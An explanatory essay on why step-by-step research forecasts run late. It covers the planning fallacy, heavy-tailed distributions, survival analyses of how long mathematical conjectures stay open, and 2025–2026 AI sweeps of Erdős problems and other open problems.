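# Heavy-tailed difficulty in research problems and why step-by-step forecasts run late

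## What are the inside view and a heavy tail?

Research problems that look alike can take very different lengths of time to solve, and people who plan research usually finish later than they forecast. Two conjectures about prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide) illustrate the difference in solving times. In 1845 Joseph Bertrand conjectured that there is a prime between n and 2n for every whole number n above 1, and Pafnuty Chebyshev proved it seven years later. Adrien-Marie Legendre, who died in 1833, had proposed that there is always a prime between n² and (n + 1)². His conjecture is also a one-line statement about how far apart primes can lie, but it was still open in 2026. An expert can see that Legendre's claim is stronger because his interval is relatively much narrower. It's much less obvious that Bertrand's conjecture would be proved in seven years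 while Legendre's would still be open after nearly two centuries.

One explanation for both facts is that difficulty is heavy-tailed, which means that very long solution times are rare, but much less rare than someone used to ordinary cases would expect. A forecaster who lists the steps of a project, estimates each and adds them up (a decomposition-based estimate) would then run late, because sooner or later one of the steps will resemble Legendre's conjecture rather than Bertrand's postulate. "Late" here always means the event comes after the forecast date.

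A problem that has been open for a long time can still be solved earlier than forecast. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the distribution of primes in 1859. It was still open in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed the proof by computer the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. A later Hindustan Times article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, cautioned that no outsider had yet reported checking that the statement in the code is actually the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

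### Two ways to forecast a project

Kahneman and Tversky gave the standard psychological account of late plans in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which later authors usually cite in its 1979 version. They distinguished two kinds of evidence. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels of that type sell.

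*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the term "inside view" for forecasting a project from its own plan and details. The outside view is a forecast based on how long comparable past projects, called the reference class, took. The planning fallacy is predicting that a task will take less time than it does, despite knowing that similar tasks ran over. Kahneman and Tversky traced it to the inside view, because planners focus on the parts of their own problem and neglect the record of past projects.

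Part of Kahneman and Tversky's argument is about probability. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good enough to work in. If there are ten such possible disturbances, each independent and with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People are bad at judging intuitively how small chances accumulate. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a margin for slippage rarely helps enough, because the planner adjusts from the original estimate and stays too close to it. The outside view relies on how long past projects took, which already includes their delays, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess what will go wrong.

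The past durations are hard to find, especially for research. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a nearly unique forecasting problem. As a partial solution, they suggested changing the unit. The absolute costs of development projects in different technologies may not be comparable, but a forecaster can still compare the percentages by which the projects went over budget. The overrun ratio, which is actual time or cost divided by the estimate, serves the same purpose. Even so, situations in which a forecaster can readily identify a comparable class are relatively rare, according to *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016).

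*Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes a rival account of the fallacy from Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie, who argued that people do consult the past but remember it inaccurately. If that's right, an outside view built from memory would contain the same error, and the forecaster would need written records.

### Thirty-seven student theses

The best-known measurement of the fallacy is in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis course and asked them to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would submit their thesis. They also asked for a best-case date, assuming that the work went as smoothly as possible, and a worst-case date, assuming that it went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual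 submission dates, which averaged 55.5 days after the survey.

| Forecast | Average predicted days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students' forecasts were too short, but predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who forecast longer times generally took longer to finish their theses.

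Buehler and colleagues ran further studies to find the reason. Students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how the work ahead would go and little about earlier assignments. The optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences with the prediction. Observers who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it. *Planning Fallacy* recounts a cross-cultural comparison that makes the same point. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

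This can happen even when people judge the work itself correctly. Wiese and colleagues distinguish performance time, the hours someone spends on a task, from completion time, the date they finish it. Predictions of completion time seem more prone to optimism, because interruptions, competing jobs and procrastination delay the finish without adding to the hours of work.

### Averages, survival and hazard

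Ten imaginary problems, all posed in the same year, are solved after 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 20 and 50 years. The mode, the most common value, is 1 year. The median, with half the cases on each side, is 4 years (midway between 3 and 5). The mean is the total of 100 years divided by ten, or 10 years. The list is right-skewed, meaning that it stretches much further above the middle than below it, and the few long cases pull the mean up.

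The survival function, S(t), is the share of problems still unsolved after time t. Here S(1) is 70%, S(5) is 40% and S(10) is 20%. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a still-open problem is solved. Three of the ten problems were solved in the first year, a hazard of 30%. The two still open after year ten took 10 and 40 more years, which gives two solutions in 50 problem-years, or a hazard of 4% a year. For a smooth curve the hazard is −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which the survival function is dropping divided by its current value.

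Now suppose someone collects these data after only thirty years. The last problem is still open, so it is a censored case, meaning the collector knows only that it takes more than thirty years. Dropping it cuts the mean to 5.6 years, little more than half the true mean. Keeping it in the list as "more than thirty" leaves the median unchanged at 4 years, which is a good reason to prefer medians with data of this kind.

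The thesis study has such a gap, because its average of 55.5 days leaves out four of the 37 students, who had not finished when the records stopped two semesters after the survey. If two semesters means about eight months, the average over all 37 was at least 75 days. The percentages in the table include these four students (29.7% is eleven out of 37).

### Three distributions

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. That is, for any rate λ > 0, however small, the probability S(t) of a value greater than t eventually lies above e^(−λt). This is a property of the whole distribution, so a list of ten cases can't establish it.

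The exponential distribution itself, with S(t) = e^(−λt), is therefore not heavy-tailed. Its hazard is constant at λ, so a problem that has been open for fifty years is exactly as likely to be solved in the next year as one posed this morning.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so increasing σ raises the mean but not the median. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its mean is always finite. Its hazard rises at first and then declines towards zero.

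The Pareto distribution is a power law: S(t) = (m/t)^α, where m is the shortest possible time and α sets how fast the tail thins out. Its hazard, α/t, falls as a problem ages. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. When the mean is infinite, the average of a growing sample never settles, because occasionally a new case is long enough to pull it up again.

All three distributions below have a median of 4 years. The lognormal also has a mean of 10 years, the same as the ten imaginary problems, and the Pareto has α = 1.

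| Distribution | Mean | Still open after 40 years | Still open after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.8 years | 0.1% | 1 in 34 million |
| Lognormal | 10 years | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Pareto | infinite | 5% | 2% |

A forecaster who had seen only the quicker half of cases would have trouble telling these distributions apart, but they differ enormously in the share of problems that last a century. Under this Pareto distribution, a problem that has already lasted fifty years has an even chance of lasting another fifty.

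Skew and heavy tails are different properties. The exponential distribution is skewed, with a mean well above its median, but its tail is not heavy. A task that takes at least two weeks, most likely three and never more than ten is also skewed, but has a hard upper limit. Forecast errors could also be heavy-tailed and symmetric, with huge misses equally common on the early and late sides. Adding up the medians of skewed steps usually gives too short a total whether or not any tail is heavy, so late schedules are weak evidence for heavy tails.

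### Why a forecast can be late

Suppose a forecaster knows the ten solution times above but not which problem has which. If she forecasts one year for every problem, the mode, seven run late. Five run late if she forecasts the median of four years, and two if she forecasts the mean of ten. If the longest time were 500 years instead of 50, her largest error with the median would be more than ten times as large, but five problems would still run late.

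A calibrated median forecast gives a date that the project has an even chance of beating. Over many separate forecasts, about half the projects will finish late, however skewed the distribution, even if its mean is infinite. The exception is a shock that hits every project at once, which can make most of them late together. A heavy tail affects how late the late half will be. So if research forecasts are late much more than half the time, the forecasters are not giving calibrated medians for the whole project, and that needs an explanation.

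Forecasters may be combining skewed estimates wrongly. Even when each step's estimate is a good median or most likely value, the total can be too short. More careful arithmetic would fix this without any new knowledge of the project.

Or forecasters may be leaving parts out. A hidden subproblem is a necessary piece of work that the forecaster didn't list, so the forecast implicitly allows no time for it. Wiese and colleagues describe the scenarios behind people's predictions as idealized and oversimplified, with peripheral elements missing. Better arithmetic can't correct for missing parts, and experiments that ask people to list the parts before estimating have had mixed results.

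The remaining cause is optimism or incentive. Optimistic forecasters believe a date that is too early, while others may, to win approval, announce one they don't believe, as Buehler and colleagues noted of government construction schemes. Incentive can't be the only cause, since Kahneman and Tversky observed that underestimates are frequent even when forecasters are penalized for them.

We can use the theses to make a first attempt at separating these causes. If the students took "as accurately as possible" to mean the single most likely date, skew alone could explain why fewer than a third of them met it. But skew can't explain why more than half also missed their worst-case dates, since nearly everyone should meet a date that assumes everything goes as poorly as it possibly could. Incentive also looks like a weak explanation, because a student gains little by misleading a telephone interviewer.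 The remaining causes are optimism and omission. The students were near the end of their projects and presumably had most of the thesis in view, which somewhat favours optimism. But omission is still plausible, because a plan for finishing a thesis seldom includes the exam or the bout of flu that delays it.

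## Do mathematical conjectures take heavy-tailed times to prove?

Mathematical conjectures are a good place to look for heavy tails, because the years they were stated and settled are often on record. Three analyses have used such dates to estimate how long conjectures take to settle. The two more careful ones found that an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, fits the data well. But one of them also tried a lognormal, which is heavy-tailed, and the data were too sparse to distinguish between the two distributions, so a heavy tail is neither established nor ruled out.

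### From 18 problems to 144

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland published a forecast in *New Scientist* about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They worked out how long 18 solved mathematical problems had taken from statement to proof, and used these times to estimate a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024.

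In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) recount two objections. One reader pointed out that the sample contained only solved problems. Bolton argued in the magazine that a single distribution assumes stable conditions, but the number of mathematicians had grown a lot over the centuries and their tools had probably improved.

Hisano and Sornette went through Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and searched for the exact years. They dropped 16 with uncertain dates, which left 144. Of these, 60 were solved and 84 were still open in January 2012.

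The number of conjectures in their data grew by about 2% a year, which means it tripled every 55 years. This growth can hide a heavy tail. Let f(τ) be the true distribution of times to proof. If a mathematician proves a conjecture today after τ years, it dates from a time when people were stating conjectures at only e^(−0.02τ) times today's rate. The times in a list of solved conjectures therefore follow

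P(τ) = C · e^(−0.02τ) · f(τ),

where C is a constant. For τ = 200 the exponential factor is e^(−4), or 1.8%. So proofs that take two centuries are about 55 times rarer in the list, compared with very quick proofs, than they would be if people had always stated conjectures at the same rate. Even if f has a heavy tail, the list won't.

Hisano and Sornette dealt with this by simulation. They generated artificial conjectures whose number grew by 2% a year, drew a time to proof for each from a candidate distribution, and adjusted the distribution until the results resembled the real data. The real data were the 42 solved and 80 open conjectures left after they removed all times under 20 years, which they did because they suspected that many quick proofs were missing.

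The best-fitting exponential had a rate of 0.01 a year, with an average of 100 years and a median of 69. The best-fitting lognormal had μ = 4.2 and σ = 1.2, with an average of 137 years and a median of 67. Distributions with exponential tails seemed to fit slightly better than those with power-law tails, but none of the differences were significant. Hisano and Sornette preferred the exponential because it was the simplest.

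One of the other candidates, a Burr distribution, had a much heavier tail than the lognormal. Its tail is like that of a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, so its mean is infinite. About 9% of conjectures drawn from it would still be open after 1,000 years. If we can't rule out this distribution, we can learn very little about the tail from the data.

### Keeping the open conjectures in the count

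AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled its own list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports the results. The group used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard way to estimate a survival function when some cases are censored.

Five imaginary conjectures show how the estimator works. Mathematicians have proved three of them, after 10, 40 and 100 years. The other two are still open after 20 and 60 years.

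- At 10 years, all five conjectures are in the count and one is solved. The share still open falls to 4/5, or 80%.
- At 20 years, one of the open conjectures leaves the count, because nobody knows yet how it will fare beyond that age. The share stays at 80%.
- At 40 years, three conjectures remain and one is solved. The share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
- At 60 years, the other open conjecture leaves the count and the share stays at 53%.
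- At 100 years, the only conjecture left is solved and the share falls to zero.

If n conjectures are in the count just before a given age and d of them are solved at that age, the estimator multiplies the share still open by 1 − d/n. A forecaster who used only the three solved conjectures would estimate that 33% are still open after 40 years, instead of 53%.

The estimator assumes that conjectures that leave the count are about as hard as those that remain. This means conjectures from 1990 should be about as likely to be resolved at a given age as conjectures from 1790 were, which is doubtful because there are so many more mathematicians now.

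An exponential with a half-life of 117 years fitted AI Impacts' curve closely, which implies a rate of about 0.6% a year and an average time to proof of 169 years. Hisano and Sornette's exponential has a half-life of only 69 years, even though both datasets come from Wikipedia, so we shouldn't treat either number as precise.

The longest time on AI Impacts' list was 750 years. The curve falls to zero there, as it does at 100 years in the example, and Bergal left this point out of the fit because the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero. Under the fitted exponential, about 1% of conjectures would still be open after 750 years, so one such case in the list isn't very surprising. But Bergal reports only an exponential fit, and a good exponential fit doesn't show that a lognormal would fit worse.

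### Exponential or lognormal?

The two distributions that Hisano and Sornette fitted are nearly identical for the first century:

| Years since statement | Still open, exponential | Still open, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 59% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 14% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1.2% |

Suppose someone had followed 122 conjectures (the size of the trimmed dataset) for 200 years. About 17 would still be open under the exponential and 22 under the lognormal, but chance alone would typically move either number by about four. The real data are much weaker evidence, because most of the conjectures are far younger than 200 years. After 1,000 years, the predicted numbers of open conjectures differ by a factor of more than 200, but almost no conjectures are that old.

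At least one conjecture took about two thousand years to prove. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, mention the honeycomb conjecture, which was on record by 36 BCE and which Thomas Hales proved in 1999. A conjecture would have about a 1 in 700 million chance of lasting that long under the exponential, and about 1 in 450 under the lognormal. This is strong evidence against a constant 1% chance of proof every year for two thousand years. It isn't overwhelming evidence for the lognormal, because the yearly chance surely changed over time, as there were very few mathematicians in the ancient world. Hisano and Sornette say that about half a dozen solved conjectures depart from their best model.

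The distributions also give different odds that an old conjecture will stay open. Under the exponential, a conjecture's age has no effect on how much longer it is likely to last. Lipton and Regan contrast this with a rule based on age. Under that rule, if you hear about a conjecture at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that its remaining life is between one third and three times its present age. For a conjecture that has been open for 300 years, the rule gives a 75% chance of lasting at least another century, compared with 37% under the exponential and 64% under the fitted lognormal.

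The age rule depends heavily on observing the problem at a random moment. Lipton heard about P versus NP within months of its precise statement in 1971. If that had been a random moment, the problem would almost certainly have been solved long before 2019. Lipton and Regan conclude that at least one of the two lines of reasoning is wrong, and they note that the constant rate at least has data behind it.

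### What is missing from the lists

Wikipedia covers notable conjectures, and a conjecture can become notable by going unproved for a long time. This makes the typical recorded time too long. Hisano and Sornette thought their data probably included far too few conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove.

Leaving quick proofs off the list also makes a heavy tail harder to see. Suppose the listed conjectures follow the exponential distribution with an average of 100 years, and for each one, another conjecture was proved within 20 years and never made the list. The true median would then be under 20 years, but nearly 7% of all conjectures would stay open for more than 200 years. An exponential distribution with a median of 20 years would leave only 0.1% open that long. The full set of conjectures would be much more spread out than the listed ones.

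The data can also miss long cases because people have forgotten the conjectures. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Forgotten, unsolved conjectures would have had some of the longest times, so leaving them out makes times look shorter and the tail thinner.

Leaving out the conjectures that are known to be open has the same effect. If Hisano and Sornette's exponential is right, conjectures take 100 years to solve on average, but the solved ones in a growing list will have taken only 33, because the rates of 0.01 and 0.02 in the formula for P(τ) add up to 0.03. This is a serious problem for Arbesman and Courtland's 18 solved problems, but much less so for the two later analyses, which kept the open cases.

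The Riemann hypothesis would be a censored case at 153 years in a list from 2012, but a solved case at 167 years in a list made after the 2026 proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer checks covered the hypothesis's statement as well as the proof.

Growth in the number of mathematicians can have the opposite effect, producing long times that have little to do with difficulty. Few people were available to work on a conjecture from 1700 in its early decades, so it may have taken much longer to prove than an equally hard conjecture from 1950. Hisano and Sornette used world population, which grew by about 1.8% a year from 1750, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, and they expected it to underestimate the growth.

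It's not clear that having more mathematicians has made proofs arrive sooner. Kang, Fu and colleagues examined 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long the proofs had taken (*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, 2024). But their sample contains only solved conjectures. If mathematicians became faster, they would also prove more of the old conjectures, which would bring the average time back up.

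The missing quick proofs and the list's young age tend to hide a heavy tail, while growth in the number of mathematicians can make one seem to exist. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger.

Fixing the list of conjectures first and then waiting avoids some of these problems. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2023) compiled 206 open conjectures and used Laplace's rule of succession to predict how many would be solved. Under this rule, a conjecture that has been open for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. The share still open after n years is 1/(n + 1), so the times to solution have the same kind of tail as a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

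Sempere's 90% intervals were 6 to 16 solutions within three years and 23 to 40 within ten. A constant rate of 1% a year would give about 6 and 20, so the total number of solutions will distinguish the two models only slowly. Comparing conjectures of different ages would be more informative. Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old conjecture a 1 in 12 chance of being solved in the next year and a 200-year-old one a 1 in 202 chance, while a constant rate gives both about 1%.

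### How did the P versus NP forecasts do?

Nobody had settled P versus NP by 2024, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. Four days earlier, after two AI companies released proofs of an algebraic version of the conjecture, Aaronson wondered in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) whether a proof of the conjecture itself would come the next day or in a year.

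Arbesman and Courtland had given a solution by 2024 a chance of about 50%, and Hisano and Sornette gave it 41%. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, so Hisano and Sornette's forecast, at 0.17, did somewhat better than Arbesman and Courtland's, at 0.25.

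However, 41% seems to be the chance that a conjecture stated in 1971 is solved by 2024, not the chance that one still open in 2012 is solved by then. Hisano and Sornette say they combined the 1% rate with growth in the number of mathematicians, but the constant rate alone gives the same figure over those 53 years: 1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%. By 2012, P versus NP had already been open for 41 of those years, and at a constant rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

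Even forecasts as different as 11% and 50% are hard to tell apart from the outcome of one problem. A forecaster who gave an 11% chance of a solution left an 89% chance of no solution, while one who gave 50% left a 50% chance. If we had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right, seeing the problem remain unsolved would raise our confidence in the first only from 50% to 64%. If the first had said 41% instead, our confidence would rise only to 54%.

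Whether P versus NP was solved between 1971 and 2024 is even weaker evidence about the tail, because the fitted lognormal gives a 42% chance of a solution in that period and the exponential gives 41%.

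## Do problems stay open because they are hard or because few people tried?

A conjecture can stay open for many years because few people worked on it, not only because it is hard. Since late 2025, AI systems have made it easier to tell these two causes apart, because a company can run the same system on hundreds of open problems and spend about the same amount on each. The results so far suggest that both explanations are partly right. Some problems that had been considered open for decades were cheap to solve or had already been solved, while most of the well-known ones remain unsolved after repeated attempts.

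Suppose two problems each need 1,000 hours of work. Mathematicians spend 500 hours a year on the first and 5 hours a year on the second, so they solve the first after two years and the second after 200, even though the two are equally hard. In general, if a problem needs D hours of work and receives r hours a year, the time to solution is T = D/r. When D and r vary independently across problems,

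Var(log T) = Var(log D) + Var(log r),

so calendar times are more spread out than difficulty is. The lognormal distribution that Hisano and Sornette fitted to conjectures had σ = 1.2, so σ² was 1.44. If yearly effort had σ = 1, difficulty would have σ² = 0.44. The mean time in years would then be about twice the median, but the mean number of hours would be only 1.25 times the median.

That value for effort is invented, and effort probably isn't independent of difficulty. If hard problems attract more mathematicians, the number of years problems stay open could even vary less than their difficulty. But a reputation for difficulty can also put people off. Many experts spent little time working directly on the Riemann hypothesis because they saw no clear path to a solution, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Something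 similar can happen with an AI system. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, found that OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was.

### What "open" means on the Erdős list

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems in papers and letters, mostly about whole numbers, graphs and arrangements of points. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. By September 2026 the list had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress.

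On the list of Erdős problems, "open" roughly means only that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, as Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had only found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Two months later Barreto posted an AI proof for problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

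AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column between October 2025 and early 2026, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, as quoted by Human Progress. Most of that help was literature search. In other cases, the models combined known theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

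The list had 420 solved problems at the end of October 2025 and 565 by the following September, an increase of 145 in ten months. The increase includes solutions by people, and possibly problems that were already solved when Bloom added them, so it doesn't measure how many problems AI solved. It still suggests that people may have done very little work on a problem that has been open for decades.

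### Trying hundreds of problems at once

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported a more systematic test. The team used Aletheia, an AI agent that writes proofs, checks them and revises them, on 700 problems that Bloom's list called open. The system screened the problems first, and human experts then evaluated what it had found. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives this breakdown:

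- Problems tried: 700
- Problems the team classed as addressed: 13
- Solutions that already existed in the literature: 8
- Solutions that seemed to be new: 5

Quanta Magazine reports nine old solutions and four new ones. Either way, the new solutions cover less than 1% of the problems tried, and about two thirds of the "open" problems the team resolved had already been solved. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports the team's view that many of the problems were open more because the literature was obscure than because they were difficult.

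We shouldn't apply that judgment to the other 687 problems. Any sweep resolves the easiest problems first, so the 13 are weak evidence about the rest. *From Solvers to Research* points out that 13 out of 700 is also not a success rate for proofs, because it counts literature searches as successes and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were really open.

In May, a different DeepMind team tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and reported that its agent had resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. For some of the others, it had settled one part or a variant of the problem.

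### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Both sweeps covered whichever problems were on the list or in formal language. For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom instead selected 68 conjectures, about a tenth of the open problems, that he considered especially difficult and interesting. All were open in August 2026, and he required that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if it came from a human.

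Each AI model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then made less systematic attempts with Astra, usually with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

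| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | Still open | 0 of 172 | None |

The repeated attempts are the best evidence here about the spread of difficulty. If all the conjectures in the table were equally hard for Astra, each attempt would have had about a 7% chance of success (14 successes in 192 attempts). The chance of ten successes in ten attempts on problems 74 and 126 would then be about 1 in 100 million, even allowing for our having picked those two problems after seeing the results. So conjectures that an expert had put in the same hard group differed enormously in difficulty for Astra. Neglect can't explain this, because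 Astra tried nearly all of them several times.

Luck mattered too. The cost of disproving problem 74 varied almost sixfold between attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments.

The yield also fell as spending rose. The first $20,000 produced two solutions, at about $10,000 each, while the next $200,000 produced three more, at about $67,000 each. If every conjecture had a constant hazard of one solution per $10,000, then $220,000 spread evenly over 68 conjectures would have solved 68 × (1 − e^(−0.32)), or about 19 of them. Two early solutions are too few to estimate the hazard well, so the gap between 19 and 5 is weaker evidence than the repeated attempts. Still, we'd expect the yield to fall if a few conjectures were much easier than the others, because the easy ones would be solved first.

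This yield curve shows that difficulty varies a lot, but not that its distribution is heavy-tailed. The unsolved conjectures are censored cases, meaning we know only that they would cost more to solve than Epoch spent. The curve so far would look the same whether they needed $2,000 each or $2 billion each.

The cost of a solution in Lean is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, in 18 pages. A later Lean version of the proof took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A conjecture with a short proof can therefore look very hard on this benchmark.

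The effort a problem takes also depends on who is trying. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that GPT-6 Astra couldn't find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry, even with expert guidance. It found one in 20 hours when it ran inside Pharos, a system from Liu's group that coordinates several AI agents. Epoch's 68 conjectures are a larger example. Epoch's own attempts had solved five of them. Two months later, by 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, many by proofs that OpenAI had released.

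### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The OpenAI release, on 6 October, is the largest test of this kind so far. Its 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, came from posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and took on average about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

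Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate. Some families are partial solutions, and many of the proofs may not hold up:

- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. It revised another fourteen.
- A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.
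- Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. The single-prompt claim matters because the release is a fair test of difficulty only if each problem received similar effort.

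### Two problems of nearly the same age

Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture on its first attempt, at a cost of $405.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which is about as old, is whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found a flow where this happens in 88 hours of work. The agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The computing reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express'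 *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

If these figures are right, two problems that had each been open for about ninety years differed in cost by a factor of several thousand. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI was in a hurry and may have spent far more than necessary. The agents could also build on years of human work that had brought mathematicians close to a solution.

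OpenAI released a Lean proof with the Navier–Stokes result, and mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was technically correct but very hard to read (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The proof uses a smooth external force acting on the fluid. OpenAI says the proof settles two of the statements in the official formulation of the problem, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. Liu doesn't count it as a solution to the unforced Millennium Problem, and mentions a dispute over whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a proof without the force. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked that proof, and Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't released the numerical part.

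### Can experts rank difficulty beforehand?

Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, listed in 2000, to be solved. If the solution stands, that prediction was right. But Hairer said this after OpenAI's announcement, and it's easier to remember a consensus that turned out to be right.

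Bloom selected his conjectures in advance, which is a better test. By late October, 51 of the 68 were still open, so he doesn't seem to have picked many easy ones by mistake. To find out how well he ranked them, Epoch would also need to run Astra with the same budget on a random sample of the rest of his list, but its benchmark doesn't include such a sample.

Experts have sometimes expected the wrong answer to a problem. Mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture before the OpenAI model found a counterexample. For problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph existed, but Astra showed by an elementary argument that it doesn't. A problem can therefore stay open despite years of effort because people are trying to prove a false statement, and still be fairly easy for someone who tries to disprove it.

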